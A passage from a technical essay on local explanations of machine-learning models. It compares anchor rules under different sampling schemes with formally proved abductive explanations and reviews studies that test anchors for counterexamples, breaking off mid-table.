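An analyst could test "homeowner" on matching rows by counting the approvals among the 40 homeowners in the data. The analyst could instead use overwriting, which changes the home-ownership answer to "yes" for all 100 applicants, leaves their other answers alone and queries the model. A third option is to ignore the data and give equal weight to all eight combinations of the other three features. The table shows the precision of each one-condition rule under these schemes, with coverage measured on the real applicants.

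| Rule | Coverage | Matching rows | Overwriting | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homeowner | 40% | 95% | 53% | 62.5% |
| guarantor | 38% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| high income | 55% | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| past default | 40% | 72.5% | 38% | 50% |

On matching rows, "homeowner" is again the best rule. With overwriting, its precision drops to 53%, the approval rate for all 100 applicants, because changing an answer that the model ignores doesn't change any decisions. The 62.5% in the last column is also the approval rate over all 16 combinations. Under either of these schemes, adding an ignored feature to a rule doesn't change its precision and cannot increase its coverage, so there is no reason for an exact search to add one.

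Overwriting also distorts the precision of "high income", raising it from 80% to 89%. Of the 55 real high earners, 40 have a past default, compared with 40 of all 100 applicants, so giving everyone a high income creates many high earners with clean records. With τ at 0.85, "high income" would pass and have higher coverage than "guarantor", although the bank refuses a fifth of its real high earners and this applicant's income had no effect on her approval.

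Research on feature weights makes the same distinction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define a conditional value, which corresponds to matching rows, and a marginal or interventional value, which corresponds to overwriting. If S is the set of named features, x_S their values in the explained input and X a random input, the two are

conditional: E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

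marginal: E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

In the second formula, the remaining values, X_rest, come from a random input whether or not that input satisfies the rule. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two formulas give the same result only when the features are independent. In the loan data, nearly every homeowner has a guarantor and no tenant does, and the two results for the rule "homeowner" differ by 42 percentage points.

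### What the software does

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues describe overwriting in their 2018 paper, although their notation D(z|A) suggests matching rows. They fix the rule's values and draw the rest of the row as a whole, which preserves the correlations among the unnamed features but breaks those between the named and unnamed ones.

Alibi also overwrites values, drawing random training rows and replacing only the columns named in the rule with values copied from rows that satisfy it (Seldon, *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*). If too few rows satisfy the whole rule, Alibi uses rows that satisfy part of it and fills in the other named values one at a time. If no training row has a number in the required range, it prints a warning and draws a number from the feature's entire range, so the altered input may not satisfy the rule.

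Alibi calculates coverage from real training rows, so its precision and coverage figures describe different populations. A user who saw "homeowner: precision 53%, coverage 40%" might conclude that the bank approves about half of its homeowners, when it actually approves 38 of the 40.

An implementation in the programming language R, *R/perturbator.tabular.R*, stays closer to the explained input. It starts from that input and copies each value the rule doesn't name from one random row with probability p. This fits Yu and colleagues' definition, in which the altered inputs lie near x. With overwriting, an altered row may share only the named values with x. But the precision now depends on p, and altering the inputs less makes any rule look more precise. For the applicant above, "homeowner" has a precision of 77% when p is 0.5 and 94% when p is 0.1. The rule with no conditions has the same precision,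 so at p = 0.1 it passes the threshold and the search returns an empty explanation.

One practical reason to overwrite values is that too few rows may match the rule. The average anchor for the neural network on the re-arrest data covers 1.1% of cases, so finding even the minimum of 59 matching samples would take more than 5,000 rows.

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, keep the real distribution and deal with the shortage by estimation. They look for a minimal set of features S for which

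P( Y = y | X_S = x_S ) ≥ π,

where y is the prediction and π the required probability. They estimate this probability with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Whenever a tree tests a feature outside S, they send the case down both branches, and they average the outcomes of the training cases that end up in all the same leaves. They then widen the values in x_S into the largest box in which the inequality still holds at every point. This is stricter than the anchor condition, which concerns an average. The anchor "income above £30,000" can have a precision of 95% even if the model refuses nearly half of the applicants just above that figure.

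The stricter condition does not solve the problem of correlated features. For the applicant above, with π = 0.90, home ownership and the guarantor each qualify alone. Amoukou and Brunel rate a feature by how often it occurs among the qualifying sets, so each scores one half. These scores correctly describe the bank's past applicants, but the model uses only one of the two features.

### Where the bins fall

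Numerical features also require a choice of bins, because the anchors search needs yes-or-no conditions. Alibi uses quartile bins by default, so each condition places the value above or below one of three cuts.

Suppose a model approves everyone who earns more than £40,000 and uses no other feature. The quartiles of income are £25,000, £35,000 and £50,000, and a third of the people between the upper two earn £40,000 or less. For an approved applicant on £45,000, the best available condition is "above £35,000". It covers half the population, including a twelfth of the population that the model rejects, so its precision is 83%. No available rule can do better, although the model itself is a one-condition rule. For an applicant on £60,000, "above £50,000" has a precision of 100%, but a reader may mistake £50,000 for the model's cut-off.

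The Alan Turing Institute warns that binning can lose important detail and create arbitrary thresholds, and this example shows both. Finer bins would help, but each cut adds a candidate rule to test. Amoukou and Brunel's method avoids bins by searching for the edges of the box directly. In 2020, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët proposed a smaller change to anchors, placing the cuts where they separate the classes. With either method, a number in a rule is evidence about the model's own cut-off only if the analyst has queried the model on both sides of that number.

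### Deleting words from a text

For text, the 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones. According to *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), the official code available in February 2023 instead used a placeholder for an unknown word by default. It replaced each word outside the rule independently with probability one half, so a typical altered review lost about half of those words. In Seldon's *anchor text*, Alibi also uses the placeholder by default, with similar words or a language model's suggestions as alternatives.

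To find out what rules this produces, Lopardo and colleagues replaced the beam search with an exhaustive one that is easier to analyse. It considers every subset of the document's words, keeps those with a precision of at least 95%, and picks the shortest, choosing the most precise if several are equally short. The search uses length rather than coverage to match the official code, which minimises length because there is often no collection of documents on which to measure coverage. An exhaustive search is impractical for a long review, but in their experiments a version that estimates precision from samples gave results very similar to the official code's.

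The classifiers they studied represent a document by how often each word occurs, multiplied by the word's inverse document frequency, which is larger for words found in few documents. The placeholder has no weight, so replacing a word with it amounts to deleting the word. Under these conditions, they prove that the exhaustive search never includes a word the model ignores, just as overwriting never favours "homeowner". The official code works from estimated precision and can include such words.

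The exhaustive search can also leave out a word the model requires. Suppose that a model calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly includes both words. If the review instead contains "very" five times, the chance that the sampler deletes all five is 1 in 32, so "good" alone has a precision of 96.9% and the search chooses the shorter rule. With four occurrences, the precision of "good" alone is 93.75% and "very" stays in the rule. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official code 100 times on each kind of review, and "very" mostly disappeared at the fifth occurrence, as the theory predicts. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together. If the anchor search did the same, "very" would survive only half the time however often it occurred, so the anchor would have to include it.

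Linear classifiers add up a score and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. Let w_j be the model's coefficient for word j, w_0 its constant term, v_j the word's inverse document frequency, m_j the number of times the word occurs in the document and a_j the number of those occurrences that the rule fixes. The remaining occurrences each survive with probability one half, so the score of an altered document has mean and variance

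μ(A) = w_0 + ½ Σ w_j v_j (m_j + a_j)

σ²(A) = ¼ Σ w_j² v_j² (m_j − a_j).

In a long document the score is a sum of many independent coin flips and so is roughly normal, which gives

prec(A) ≈ Φ( μ(A) / σ(A) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fixing one occurrence of word j raises the mean by ½ w_j v_j. Lopardo and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the search on this approximation adds words in descending order of w_j v_j until the precision reaches the threshold, and never adds a word that counts against the prediction. For a linear model, then, an anchor is the top of a list of weighted words, cut off at the point where those words are enough.

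Neural networks behave approximately linearly over small changes in their input, so Lopardo and colleagues conjectured that the same ordering would hold with w_j replaced by the partial derivative of the network's output with respect to word j, which is how fast the output changes as that word's value changes. They trained networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers on three sets of reviews and compared each anchor with the words at the top of the predicted ranking. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words two sets share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. "Uncertain" documents here are those to which the model gave a probability below 0.75, and a dash means there was no figure.

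| Model | Restaurants: all | Uncertain | Yelp: all | Uncertain | IMDB: all | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (linear) | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Network, 10 layers | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Network, 20 layers | 0.73 | – | 0.60 | – | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The agreement is good for uncertain predictions and patchy for the rest. Two three-word rules that share two words have a Jaccard index of 0.5, so the 0.32 for the linear model is a weak match, even though the theory applies most directly to that model. Lopardo and colleagues explain that when a model is very confident, many short rules pass the threshold, and the official code, which lacks their final step of taking the most precise rule, chooses among them more or less at random.

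The result for networks is an empirical regularity observed in networks that read word counts, which are much simpler than current language models. Where it holds, anyone with access to the gradients can predict most of an anchor without running the search. The anchor adds a cutoff to the ranking, marking where the words become enough to keep the prediction, and the example with "very" shows how much that cutoff depends on the sampler.

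### Covering parts of a picture

For images, it is even less clear what should replace the parts outside the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues laid other photographs over them. According to its documentation, Alibi fills each masked patch with the patch's own average colour unless the user supplies pictures to lay over it. The user also sets the fraction of patches to change, which is 0.5 in the documentation's example. This fraction works like p in the R version, because patches left unchanged can keep the prediction stable even though they are not in the rule.

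A flat patch of colour removes detail, while another photograph adds objects that the classifier may recognise, so the same prediction can have different anchors under the two options. *GANchors* (2019) argues that the original method's images do not represent the classifier's training data, and proposes filling in the rest of the picture with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. But if the generative model has learned that beagles usually stand on grass, it may add grass whenever the rule fixes a beagle's ear. The rule's precision then depends partly on the grass, which is not part of the rule, just as using real homeowners also brought in their guarantors.

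### Different rules from repeated runs

Two runs can return different rules even when the model, the input and the sampling scheme are fixed. In the loan example with overwriting and τ = 0.90, "high income" has a true precision of 89% and the largest coverage of the four rules. Telling 89% from 90% takes more than 5,000 queries, and a run whose samples happen to favour "high income" will return it instead of "guarantor".

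When Amoukou and Brunel added tiny amounts of noise to an input, they found on average about 7 to 14 different anchors, depending on the data. On Compas, a data set about the risk that defendants reoffend, they found seven different rules even without noise. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) ran anchors and their own method, LORE, ten times on the same inputs and compared the features in the resulting rules. LORE was more stable on all three data sets and for every model they tried. It generates about 1,000 inputs close to the original, balanced between those that keep the prediction and those that change it, then fits a decision tree to them and takes its rule from the tree.

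Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which also proposes one, found significant differences in consistency between four explanation methods across 46 data sets, so instability is not simply an unavoidable result of random sampling. Several different rules can all have a precision above 95%, so instability does not show that the rules are false, but it does undermine reading a single anchor as *the* reason for a decision. An applicant who is told that her guarantor was enough, and on asking again is told that her income was, has grounds for complaint even if both statements are accurate. Fixing the random seed, as Alibi allows, produces the same rule each time but leaves the alternatives hidden.

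### Realistic or unrealistic inputs

The case for realistic inputs is that a model's behaviour matters most on the kinds of input it receives in use. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a trained network that makes the same decision for every past applicant. No tenant in the data has a guarantor, so the data don't determine how the network treats tenants who do. Suppose it ignores their guarantors. On matching rows, "guarantor" still has a precision of 100%. Overwriting gives everyone a guarantor, which turns 60 of the 100 test inputs into tenants with guarantors, and precision drops to 55%. The beam search then returns "homeowner and guarantor", adding a condition only because of how the network treats a kind of person who has never applied.

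Whether that counts as a fault depends on the question. It is clutter for an applicant who wants to know how the bank treats people like her, but an auditor would want to know about it, because it is a real property of the network and will matter as soon as the bank accepts guarantors for tenants. Using matching rows could not have revealed it. That method would also have attributed decisions made on other grounds to home ownership. If the correlated feature were race or sex, the same mistake could lead to a false accusation of discrimination or hide real discrimination.

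Overwriting is therefore the better default for finding which features affect a model's output, provided that the model could plausibly receive the altered inputs. This is easy to ensure for a form with four yes-or-no answers but hard for a review with half its words missing. Weighting all combinations equally departs further from the data than overwriting does, and is mainly useful for methods such as model counting, which tally a rule's successes over a whole space of inputs.

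An analyst with a table of past cases can also report precision under both schemes, since the matching-row figure requires only the model's predictions on those cases. For "guarantor" under the bank's original formula, both figures are 100%. For "homeowner" they are 95% and 53%, and a gap that large is a reason to look for a correlated feature before telling anyone that owning a home secured the loan.

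## Rules proved to hold for every possible input

Every precision figure so far has depended on which inputs the analyst chose to test. A proof that a rule holds at every point of the feature space doesn't depend on that choice. But the proof requires the model's formula or weights, not just its predictions, and can take hours for a large neural network.

### Abductive explanations

Marques-Silva traces this work to two research teams that began independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, studied classifiers that calculate the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold, which gives a yes or a no for each combination of features. The team looked for minimal sets of features that, once fixed, make all the others irrelevant to the decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations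 for Machine Learning Models*, extended the idea to any model expressible as constraints for an automated solver.

Let v be the explained input and c = f(v) its class. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if

for every x in the feature space: if x_i = v_i for all i in S, then f(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of this kind, and writing out its values gives a conjunctive rule.

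One decision can have several such explanations. Shih and colleagues use a small university admissions model, which admits a student if it puts the probability of admission at 50% or more. It has four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades. A student with all four scores 99.7%. Work experience and good grades alone are enough, because even a repeat applicant who failed the exam would score 90.6% with them. Their probabilities for all 16 combinations of features yield two more explanations. A first application, an exam pass and good grades are enough without work experience (61.1%), and work experience, a first application and an exam pass are enough without good grades (56.4%). A student who saw only the first explanation might wrongly conclude that poor grades would have led to rejection.

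### Dropping one feature at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues find an abductive explanation by deletion. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in the explained input. It then frees one feature at a time and uses a solver to check whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes that feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free.

A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist. For the loan model, the constraints are the formula "approved if and only if (I and N) or G", the values still fixed, and the requirement that the model refuse the application. Any solution is a counterexample, an application that satisfies the candidate rule but the model refuses. If there is no solution, the rule holds for every possible application.

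The applicant in the preceding section has a home, a high income, a past default and a guarantor.

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the model refuse? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | income, default record, guarantor | no | leave free |
| Income | default record, guarantor | no | leave free |
| Default record | guarantor | no | leave free |
| Guarantor | none | yes, with a low income and no guarantor | fix again |

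The result is {guarantor}, after four solver calls. The solver would reject both misleading anchors for this applicant, "homeowner" and "high income", because one counterexample is enough to reject a rule, however rare that counterexample is among real applicants.

One pass through the features is enough, because when a feature fails the test, a counterexample exists, and freeing more features later cannot remove it. The method therefore needs only one solver call per feature, although the number of possible inputs can double with each feature added.

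The order in which the algorithm frees features can affect the result. Suppose another applicant has a high income, no past default and a guarantor. If the algorithm frees the guarantor first, it ends with {income, default record}, but if it frees income first, it ends with {guarantor}. Both sets are minimal because neither contains an unnecessary feature, but only the second is the smallest possible.

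### Sufficient sets and the changes that defeat them

Contrastive explanations answer "why not?" by giving the minimal sets of features whose change can alter the class. The approval of a tenant with a high income, no past default and no guarantor has two contrastive explanations, {income} and {default record}, and only one abductive explanation, {income, default record}.

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The smallest hitting set for {income} and {default record} contains both features, and it is the abductive explanation. In general, every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive set, changing the contrastive features could change the class while the sufficient set stayed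 fixed. That is impossible, because fixing the sufficient set guarantees the class.

For the applicant with a high income, no past default and a guarantor, the abductive explanations are {income, default record} and {guarantor}. She would be refused only if she lacked the guarantor and at least one of the other two advantages, so her contrastive explanations are {income, guarantor} and {default record, guarantor}.

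*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) showed that a generalised form of this duality connects explanations with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's answer. The paper's algorithms compute either one from the other.

Ignatiev and colleagues also use the duality to find the smallest explanation. Their second algorithm starts by fixing nothing, and each counterexample from the solver adds a set of features, at least one of which must be fixed. For the last applicant, the first counterexample might remove her income and her guarantor. The algorithm then fixes one of these, say income, and the next counterexample removes her default record and her guarantor. The guarantor is the only feature in both sets, so the algorithm now fixes it alone, and the solver proves that no counterexample remains.

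### How hard the computation is

For a neural network, each solver call is a verification problem that asks whether any input in a certain region receives a different class. Bassan and Katz (2022) note in *Towards Formal XAI* that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The deletion algorithm has to solve one such problem per feature.

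Finding a smallest explanation is harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues place it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level includes NP. The problem is to decide whether fixing some set of at most k features preserves the class whatever values the other features take. Checking even one candidate set is a verification problem, and there may be very many candidates.

Bassan and Katz settle for a minimal explanation and bound how much larger it can be than the smallest one. If changing one feature alone can flip the prediction, every explanation must contain that feature. If changing a pair of features can flip it, every explanation must contain at least one of the two. Counting these requirements gives a lower bound on the size of any explanation. If the bound is five and the deletion algorithm has found an explanation with seven features, that explanation is at most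 1.4 times as long as the smallest.

These hardness results concern the worst case for a whole family of models and don't determine how long a particular proof takes. Marques-Silva argues that researchers read too much into them. Modern solvers routinely solve logical formulas with millions of true-or-false variables, and he cites work on random forests in which proved explanations took less time to compute than heuristic ones. He also lists decision trees among the models for which computing one explanation takes only polynomial time.

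Linear models are easier still. On the scorecard version of the loan model, the applicant with a home, a high income, a past default and a guarantor has three points, one more than she needs. She could lose one point if her income is freed and two if the guarantor is. Freeing home ownership or default history can't lower her score, because home ownership earns no points and she already has the worse default record. An analyst can free features in order of possible loss, smallest first, until the spare point is gone. The features still fixed form a smallest explanation, again {guarantor}.

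Sorting takes up most of this procedure's running time. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features. It also works for naive Bayes models like the admissions example. Shih and colleagues had earlier converted such models into decision diagrams, which can grow to about 2^(n/2) in size for n yes-or-no features.

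### Neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Most of the networks in this research use ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues encode each unit with linear constraints and a switch that is either 0 or 1, depending on which case applies. A solver for mixed integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can then look for an input that keeps the fixed features but gives another class a score at least as high as the predicted class. This search is slow because the solver may have to try many combinations of switch values.

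Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, avoid some of these searches with interval arithmetic. In their worked example, a network has two inputs, 0.7 and 0.2, and its two outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the first class wins. If the second input can vary between 0.2 and 0.5, adding and subtracting ranges puts the first output between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. The lowest value for the first class is still above the highest for the second, so the second input can be dropped without calling the solver. Overlapping ranges would have proved nothing, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. The solver would then be needed, but the ranges would settle some of the switches in advance.

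De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, work with much larger networks but prove less. They let each free pixel change by at most a fixed amount, ε, instead of letting it take any value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also restricts its guarantee to a neighbourhood of the explained input. A rule proved this way is guaranteed to hold only for images close to the original, so the proof doesn't establish whole-space sufficiency.

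De Palma and colleagues also set a limit of 60 seconds per query on their larger networks. In the standard method, if the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, that pixel stays in the explanation. They instead mark it as unknown and let it keep varying while they test later pixels, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The final explanation includes the unknown pixels and those for which the verifier found a counterexample.

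The table gives average times per explanation. MNIST contains handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Digits contains similar images with 64 features each, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The first two rows come from Gomes and colleagues, who use the method of Ignatiev and colleagues as their baseline. The last three come from De Palma and colleagues, who use the standard treatment of timeouts as theirs.

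| Network | Data | Free features may vary | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 12 neurons | Digits | over their full range | 19 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 6 layers of 8 neurons | MNIST | over their full range | 7.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 24,600 activations | MNIST | by up to 0.25 | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 230,000 activations | MNIST | by up to 0.25 | 4.0 hours | 74 minutes |
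| 230,000 activations | CIFAR-10 | by up to 16/255 | 7.1 hours | 109 minutes |

The gains in the first two rows don't extend to every network. On MNIST with four layers of eight neurons, the new method of Gomes and colleagues took 2,444 seconds for 20 explanations, while the old one took 1,456. They describe the overhead of calculating ranges as minimal, but their own figures contradict this. For the larger MNIST network, the solver accounted for 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds, so nearly all the time went on work outside the solver. Better code might make their method much faster.

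The last two rows are averages over only three images each. For the MNIST images, the standard explanations kept 452 of the 784 pixels on average, all of them because the verifier ran out of time. These explanations are sufficient within the ε limit, but nobody knows whether they are minimal. The new method kept slightly more pixels, 457, but found counterexamples for 207 of those pixels. These counterexamples don't quite prove that a pixel is needed, because the unknown pixels were also free to vary. According to De Palma and colleagues, proving that an explanation is minimal is still feasible only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU units.

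The largest network here has 17 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama 3, which the anchors algorithm can handle.

### Allowing a few exceptions

Allowing some error can make rules shorter. A probabilistic explanation, as in Amoukou and Brunel's method, only has to preserve the class with at least a chosen probability, so it again depends on a distribution over inputs. For a small enough model, though, an analyst can calculate that probability exactly by counting all the inputs.

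The bank approved the tenant for her high income and clean record. If her income is fixed and all combinations of the other features are given equal weight, the model approves three combinations in four. At a threshold of 0.7, her explanation can therefore shrink from {income, default record} to {income}.

The deletion algorithm can miss this shorter answer. Suppose it frees home ownership first and then tries to free income. With her default record and her lack of a guarantor still fixed, the model approves only half of the combinations, so income has to stay. Her default record has to stay for the same reason. Freeing the guarantor then succeeds, and the algorithm stops at {income, default record}, although either feature alone would now be enough. This cannot happen when the rule must hold for every input, because freeing more features never removes a counterexample. But freeing more features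 can raise the probability that the decision stays the same, so one pass no longer guarantees a minimal set when the test is probabilistic.

### Intervals instead of exact values

With numerical features, even a short abductive explanation may apply to almost nobody, because it fixes exact values. A rule about patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old is less useful than one about patients between 175 and 185 cm who are in their fifties. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) widen each value into an interval such that the rule is still proved to hold.

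Their simpler method, Onestep, takes the features in turn. For each one, it finds the nearest values above and below the original at which the class could change, and sets the bounds just inside them. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least £50,000, and an applicant has an income of £40,000 and savings of £30,000. If Onestep starts with income, it lowers the income bound to £20,000. The savings bound must then stay at £30,000, because anything lower would allow totals below £50,000.

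Their second method, Twostep, first widens each interval part of the way, then widens each as far as it will go. If it goes halfway in the first step, it ends with the rule "income of at least £25,000 and savings of at least £25,000". Both rules are correct for every possible applicant, and which one covers more people depends on who applies.

Rocha Filho and colleagues tested both methods on 12 data sets, with linear models and with neural networks that had one hidden layer. Each explanation took less than a fifth of a second for the linear models and up to about five seconds for the networks. They highlight that Twostep increased average coverage by up to 72.6%. That figure comes from a data set of 214 glass samples, where the average rule for the neural network covered 2.52 samples, up from 1.46.

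### Proofs over a sample

A company may refuse to reveal its model's weights, and some models are hard to encode as constraints. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) therefore requires a rule to hold for every input in a given sample rather than in the whole feature space. The sample can come from past data or from queries to the model.

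The method relies on duality. For each case in the sample that has a different class, it lists the features on which that case differs from the explained one. Changing those features changes the class, so the explanation must include at least one feature from every list. Finding a minimal explanation, one from which no feature can be removed, takes time proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of cases. Finding an explanation with the fewest features is NP-hard, though easier in theory than the same task over the whole feature space.

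In the loan data, an explanation that holds over the sample can fail for other applicants. The bank refused 35 low-income tenants, none of whom has a past default or a guarantor. Of the three groups of approved applicants, one differs from these tenants on all four features, one on home ownership and guarantor, and one on income only. The explanations over the sample for each tenant's refusal are therefore {income, home ownership} and {income, guarantor}. The second holds for every possible applicant. The first is the rule "if neither a homeowner nor on a high income, then refused", which, as shown earlier, fails for a low-income tenant with a guarantor. Nothing in the sample distinguishes the two. Marques-Silva and colleagues call such explanations optimistic, because new data can contradict them.

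The method works on large tables. The 30 data sets in their experiments had between 1,000 and more than a million rows and between 10 and 250 features, and extracting one abductive explanation took at most 71 seconds. This excludes the time spent first computing all the contrastive explanations, which reached almost nine hours on one data set. The algorithm can also run without this step.

They treat any two values that aren't identical as different, a weakness that speed doesn't fix. If nobody else in the sample earns exactly £43,217, that income alone counts as a perfect explanation of the applicant's result, whatever the model does with income. Grouping numbers into bins would prevent this but bring back the difficulties with bins described earlier.

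### Long rules and impossible inputs

Proved rules are often too long to read. An explanation made of 452 pixels, for example, includes more than half of the picture. Replacing exact values with intervals doesn't always help either. On a data set with 34 features, the rules of Rocha Filho and colleagues covered an average of 1.02 of the 351 rows, so a typical rule applied to almost nothing but the explained case and was hardly better than a complete description of the input.

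Bassan and Katz propose explaining decisions with bundles of related features instead of single features. This shortens the explanation, but a whole bundle stays in if any part of it matters. Sometimes the explanation is long because the model can't be described accurately by a short one. If changes to hundreds of different pixels can push a classifier into another class, no short rule about pixels holds for every input, and an anchor is shorter only because it allows some exceptions and is tested on samples that miss others. Length is much less of a problem for a form with a few well-chosen questions. The proved rule for the loan applicant has one condition, as does the misleading anchor.

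The other objection is that a proof covers inputs that could never occur. For example, the trained network from the preceding section ignores tenants' guarantors. For the applicant with a home, a past default and a guarantor, its proved rule is {home ownership, guarantor}. If the bank never accepts guarantors for tenants, home ownership is in the rule only because of applicants who cannot exist. The problem is worse with images because most combinations of pixel values look like static, and a pixel may stay in the explanation only because some pattern of static would change the class.

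Limiting the changes to ε excludes the static, but also realistic changes, such as a digit written with a longer stroke. An analyst can instead give the solver background knowledge about which inputs are possible, such as "only homeowners have guarantors". The rule for the network then shrinks to {guarantor}, but it is guaranteed to hold only if that knowledge is true. The shorter rule fails if the bank later accepts guarantors for tenants, although the longer one still holds.

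### The same proof for different programs

A proved rule describes what the model decides, not how it computes the decision, even though the solver works from the model's weights. Shih and colleagues define their explanations on the classifier's decision function, which specifies its behaviour "independently of how the classifier is implemented". The two-step loan program and the scorecard therefore have the same abductive and contrastive explanations for every applicant.

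For a neural network, the constraints include every unit, but the solver only checks whether the output can change, and the explanation contains input features and no units. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same valid explanations, though the proofs may take different amounts of time.

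## How often anchors hold beyond the inputs they were tested on

An anchor's precision guarantee covers only the altered inputs that the algorithm samples. Other researchers have since tested anchors against every possible combination of feature values, against realistic combinations, and against each other. Anchors did badly in most of these tests, but the results varied widely. In one study, 3% of anchors had at least one exception on one data set, compared with more than 99% on two others.

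Most of the testers had an interest in the outcome. Marques-Silva, who worked on the proved rules described in the preceding section, wrote or co-wrote four of the seven studies below, and the other three propose rival methods. The definitions are precise enough for anyone to repeat the tests, but a standard that requires proof favours proved rules.

### Counting every input that satisfies a rule

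The earliest tests date from 2019, a year after the main anchors paper, and use small models. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, worked with binarized neural networks, in which every weight and activation is either +1 or −1. A program can translate such a network exactly into a logical formula F. If A is the rule, c its class and V a description of the valid inputs, the rule's precision over all valid inputs is

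#( F and A and V and class = c ) / #( F and A and V ),

where # stands for the number of solutions. For "homeowner" in the loan example, this is 5/8, the 62.5% given earlier.

The formulas for real data are much larger. The income formula had about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses, so the team used a program that estimates the number of solutions. Its typical error in earlier studies was about 4%. The networks had roughly 25 neurons per layer, and their accuracy was 82% on incomes, 83% on Lending Club loans and 63% on re-arrests. For each data set, the team generated anchors for 300 random inputs with a precision threshold of 0.95, then compared the precision reported by the anchors algorithm with the precision calculated from the estimated solution count.

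| Data | Reported precision | Mean gap, all inputs | Mean gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | about 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Re-arrest | about 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending Club | about 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The average income anchor therefore held for about 65% of the inputs it covered, not 99%. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's estimates are unrealistically high for some data sets. That is a little unfair, because the two figures measure different things. The anchors algorithm fills in the unnamed features from real rows, while the count gives every combination equal weight, however unrealistic. But anyone who read "99%" as a fact about the network alone would be badly misled, because that figure also depends on the data.

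The last column of the table counts only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features the rule leaves free. The gap narrows, most of all for income, but many of these "nearby" inputs still differ considerably from the original, because there are far more ways to change four features than to change one. With eight free features and four possible values for each, 76% of the nearby inputs differ from the original in exactly four features. The test therefore provides little evidence about people who differ from the applicant in only one or two features.

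### Searching for a single counterexample

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested whether anchors guarantee the model's prediction for every possible input that satisfies them. They encoded boosted trees as constraints and used a solver to look for a counterexample to each anchor. Each check required one solver call, which took 0.05 to 1.3 seconds on average, depending on the data.

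They illustrate the test with a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, each tree tests one yes-or-no feature, and the class with the highest score wins. For a pit viper, the anchors algorithm returned this rule: if an animal has no hair, gives no milk, is not toothed and has no fins, then it is a reptile. A toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

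The model's scores, which Ignatiev and colleagues print in full, imply that a sparrow is also a counterexample, so the toad is not a rare exception. A sparrow meets the anchor's conditions because it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, but its feathers give "bird" the highest score. The model also never uses hair or teeth, so two of the anchor's four conditions have the same flaw as "homeowner" in the loan example.

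The team also repaired faulty anchors. Their program starts from the full description of the input and applies the deletion algorithm, testing the anchor's own conditions for removal last so that the new rule tends to resemble the old one. The repaired rule for the pit viper is that an animal with no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail is a reptile. It keeps two of the original conditions, and each of its six conditions rules out one of the six other classes. For example, feathers would have made the animal a bird, and the lack of a tail could have made it an amphibian.

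The models in the main experiment had 50 trees per class, each up to three questions deep. The team generated an anchor for every distinct row of five data sets. The German data describe credit applicants. The last three columns give the average number of conditions in the anchors, the repaired rules, and the shortest rules that hold everywhere.

| Data (features) | Anchors tested | With a counterexample | Anchor length | Repaired length | Shortest valid length |
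|---|---|---|---|---|---|
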